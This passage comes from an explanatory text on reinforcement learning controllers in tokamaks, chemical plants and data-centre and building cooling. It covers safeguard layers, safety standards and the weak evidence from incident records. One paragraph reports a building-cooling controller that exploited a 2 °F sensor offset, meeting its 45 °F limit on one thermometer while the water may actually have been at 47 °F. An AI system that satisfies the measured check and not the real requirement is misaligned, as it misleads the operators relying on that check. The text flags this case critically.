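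The researchers then changed the simulator so that the temperature and density profiles stayed constant within each episode but were scaled by a different random factor in the next. Policies trained this way held the shape within about 1.5 cm and the centre within 1 cm, and changes in heating no longer visibly moved the centre. Randomising the simulator helped here because the researchers had seen which condition was missing.

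In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied a PPO policy to a tokamak in China. The policy receives the plasma's vertical displacement and sets the voltage of one coil. The researchers built a simulator from one recorded discharge and trained the policy in it for 100,000 steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or ten seconds of plasma time. They then compared controllers in a simulation of a different discharge, with noise and a one-millisecond delay.

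| Controller | Time to settle within 5 mm (ms) | Accumulated error, later errors weighted more | Coil voltage (V, root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 | 6.7 | 35.7 |
| Linear quadratic regulator | Never | 96.1 | 37.7 |
| Regulator with integral term | 79 | 9.2 | 36.8 |
| RL policy | 10 | 14.1 | 24.4 |
| RL policy with integral term | 19 | 3.1 | 30.3 |

The plain policy settled quickly and used the least voltage, but it accumulated twice as much error as PID. Adding an integral term cut that error by 78%. The same term also corrected the linear quadratic regulator, which had kept a large offset because its model came from the other discharge. The weakness was therefore the missing integral action, and had little to do with whether the controller was learned.

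On the real machine, RL controlled the vertical position in more than ten discharges. For seven representative discharges, Xing and colleagues report average errors of typically 1 to 5 mm, comparable to those of the machine's PID controller, with less actuator effort. The policy acted only within a set time window, and the ordinary control system ran outside it. In the discharge they describe in most detail, the window lasted 200 milliseconds. Ten windows of that length total two seconds, or 20,000 control steps, which is enough for a fair test of fast feedback but far too short for equipment to wear or foul.

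### A distillation column and a gas plant

The longest record comes from a factory in Japan that makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Its controller uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement learning algorithm that the automation company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed. FKDPP is not deep RL, because it evaluates a new situation by its similarity to stored examples (a kernel method) instead of with a neural network. The record is therefore evidence about putting a learned policy into a plant, but not much evidence about how neural networks behave there.

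The policy controls a distillation column where operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa (2022) states that neither PID nor the plant's more advanced control methods could do this automatically. In the first test, the policy ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and all products met the specification.

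The owner, now called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. The same policy remained in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The 40% applies only to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not to the whole plant's steam use. The comparison is also with people turning valves by hand, and a modern predictive controller might have saved much of the same steam.

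An ENEOS manager quoted in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* said that by 2026 the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems. Yokogawa sponsored the article, and all the figures come from the two companies, but it still helps explain why the project worked. ENEOS left well-functioning PID loops alone and chose a task that still needed frequent manual work. Engineers trained the policy in a simulator and compared its behaviour with past operating data. For six months, operators then reviewed each recommendation and typed in the ones they accepted. This tests more than shadow mode does, because the accepted actions reach the plant.

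Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses several FKDPP policies together. They control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with an amine solution, which the plant then regenerates with steam. Aramco and Yokogawa introduced the policies in three phases, extending them section by section to the core of the process. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial results from a continuing evaluation: 10% to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electric power and far fewer manual interventions. The announcement omits how long the policies had run and what they were compared with, so changes in weather, feed gas or production could account for part of the savings.

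These projects fit the forecast by Badgwell and Bartusiak in *A practitioner’s assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications*. The two require an industrial controller to be, among other things, free of offset and stable at least on its nominal model, and they do not expect deep RL to replace PID or MPC. They see more promise in using it to tune controllers, advise operators during upsets and manage slow plant-wide disturbances. The ENEOS policy does more than advise operators, but it too took over work that people had been doing.

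### Cooling data centres and buildings

Google's learned system also only gave advice at first. From 2016, it recommended cooling settings to data centre managers, who decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this cut the energy used for cooling by about 40%. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let a new version control the cooling directly.

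Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a system that controls cooling in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system rejects combinations that would break its limits or whose predictions are too uncertain, and sends the best remaining one to the data centre. Google reported that, compared with past performance, energy use per unit of cooling was 12% lower at launch and about 30% lower after nine months. This comparison cannot separate the controller's effect from other improvements made in the meantime. Google deliberately restricted the system to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings.

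Whether Google's data-centre controller counts as reinforcement learning (RL) is open to argument. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it without a public primary source showing that it uses RL rather than predictive control. The survey does count Google's later work on commercial buildings, although Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, call its core algorithm similar to the one in the data centres. The classification is disputed because both systems predict the results of many possible actions and pick the best, which resembles model predictive control with a learned model.

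Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, provide the best-documented test of energy savings. Their controller chose up to 12 settings for the chillers, cooling towers and pumps that supply a building with cold water, including temperature setpoints for the ordinary controllers below it. They tested it at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

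They had no accurate simulator, so the controller learned from recorded operation and retrained every day. At each five-minute step it considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings. Ten networks predicted the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the most extreme value of each of 24 limited quantities. The controller discarded a combination if

average prediction + standard deviation > limit,

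where the standard deviation measures how much the ten networks disagree. If the water must stay below 45 °F and the networks predict a peak of 44.6 °F on average, a standard deviation of 0.3 lets the combination pass, and one of 0.6 excludes it. Of the remaining combinations, the controller usually took the one with the lowest energy use, with an allowance for uncertainty. In 5% of steps it tried a less certain one in order to learn.

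The learned controller and Trane's rule-based one alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers compared only hours with similar weather and building load, and excluded the two hours after each switch. The learned controller used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use complex. Trane's rules were a reasonable baseline because engineers had tuned them for the project. The savings were largest in cool weather at low load and smaller when the equipment ran near capacity, so they might have been smaller in a high-summer test.

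The faults in this trial are as instructive as the savings:

- The early networks ignored the actions in their input. The rule-based controller had rarely varied its settings, so the networks could predict its data well from the state alone. They were then useless for choosing an action. The researchers found this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with the one engineers expected. Dropping the old data helped, although they were about ten times as plentiful as the new.
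- Some limits contradicted each other, so that no permitted action remained. Facility managers had never had to write down all their limits mathematically, and some of the first versions were too strict. Both controllers sometimes broke the limits on measured quantities, at comparable rates.
- Fouling reduced the chillers' performance over months, and cleaning restored it at once. Temperature sensors drifted in the same way and jumped when someone recalibrated them.

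The controller also learned to work around a sensor error. A chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, where a limit of 45 °F applied. The controller therefore set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced a reading of 45 °F in the pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it is one if the pipe's thermometer is right. If the chiller's thermometer is the accurate one, the water is at 47 °F and exceeds the limit, even though the pipe's thermometer reads 45 °F.

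### The layers outside the policy

None of the industrial projects relied on the policy alone to keep the plant safe. Their safeguards are layered, so each one can act if the one before it fails.

| Layer | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on commands | Restricts how far and how fast the policy can move an actuator or setpoint | Rule-based limits at ENEOS, voltage limits on EXL-50U |
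| Second check on site | Compares each command with limits stored in the local control system | Google's data centres |
| Conventional controller in reserve | Takes over if the policy breaks a limit, fails or reaches the end of its test | Google, Trane, EXL-50U |
| Alarms and operators | Alert people, who can switch the policy off | ENEOS, MuVacAS |
| Interlocks and emergency shutdown | Stop equipment, whatever the controller commands | ENEOS, Fadhili, MuVacAS |

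A safety filter would belong near the top of this table. The interlocks at the bottom are usually in place before the policy, and Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that those at Fadhili remained intact.

A rate limit can slow the backup as well as the policy, so it should apply only to the policy's commands. Suppose a faulty policy in the example loop suddenly demands full heating, and a backup takes over once the tank is more than 2 °C too hot. Without a rate limit, the backup takes over after three minutes, when the tank is 2.7 °C too hot, and full cooling cuts the error to 1.4 °C a minute later. If the heater can change by only 0.5 a minute, the tank takes four minutes to pass 2 °C. But the backup then needs eight minutes to go from full heating to full cooling, and the error climbs to 3.0 °C in the meantime.

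Handing over control can itself disturb the plant. If the policy is holding the tank at its setpoint with u = −1.2 against a disturbance of 0.6, a PI controller whose accumulated sum starts at zero would set the heater to 0, and the tank would be 0.6 °C too hot a minute later. With the controller u = −1.5x − 0.3S from the section on steady offset, starting the sum S at 4 gives −1.2 and avoids the jump. Gamble and Gao include such a smooth transfer among their eight safety mechanisms, along with continuous monitoring and an automatic return to a neutral state.

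Operators need a reason to trust the switch and enough time to use it. The ENEOS operators learned what normal behaviour looked like by reviewing recommendations for six months. An operator can intervene in a distillation column that needed attention every 15 minutes, but nobody can react to a plasma that moves within milliseconds, so a tokamak needs automatic protection.

Interlocks are the last of these layers, and they work best when they rarely have to act, so a sound interlock doesn't justify a policy that runs too close to the limit. If a controller drives a vessel to its interlock once in ten years, and the interlock fails to act in 1% of cases, the vessel goes unprotected about once in 1,000 years. The penalty-trained policy in the section on limits broke its limit 1.4 times a day. With that policy, the plant would rely on the interlock every day, and if the interlock were broken,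 the vessel would go unprotected within about a day.

### Standards and official guidance

IEC 61511 is the main international standard for such protection in the process industries. It covers safety instrumented systems, which are the sensors, logic and valves that shut a process down. It makes no special provision for learned controllers, but its general approach applies to them. Engineers analyse what could go wrong and how often, then decide how much each protective layer has to reduce the risk. The standard calls for the safety system to be independent enough of the ordinary control system that a fault in one does not disable the other. It also lets engineers credit the ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. A learned policy is part of that ordinary system, so even a very good record of obeying limits would not justify replacing an interlock with it.

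ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, addresses AI more directly but imposes no requirements. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that controls equipment while conventional safety functions protect it. The ENEOS and Fadhili projects follow the second pattern, which is much easier to justify because the safety case rests on devices that engineers already know how to assess.

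In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and other countries issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical equipment. They advise operators to check whether they need AI for the task, to keep people responsible for safety, and to have a way of running the plant when the AI fails. They also warn about the network connections an AI system adds. The first autonomous version of Google's data centre controller depended on such a connection because it computed its commands in the cloud. The data centre's local system checked those commands and could fall back on its own rules if the connection failed.

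### What is known about incidents

The published accounts of the ENEOS, Fadhili, Google, Trane and MuVacAS controllers describe no accident caused by a learned policy. This is weak evidence of safety, because companies wrote or sponsored most of these accounts and have little reason to publicise projects that went badly. A dangerous action that an interlock stopped would also cause no accident and might never be reported. Luo and colleagues explain what makes their controller hand control back to the rules, but not how often this happened. Rodriguez-Llorente and colleagues do not say whether the automatic shutdown ever activated.

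Even a complete and honest record would be short. The 3/n rule from the previous section also applies to operating time. After four years without a problem, the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate is 3/4 per year, or one problem every 16 months. This assumes a constant rate, which an ageing plant may not have. Showing by operation alone that a controller causes fewer than one dangerous event in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years without such an event, or ten years at 300 similar plants.
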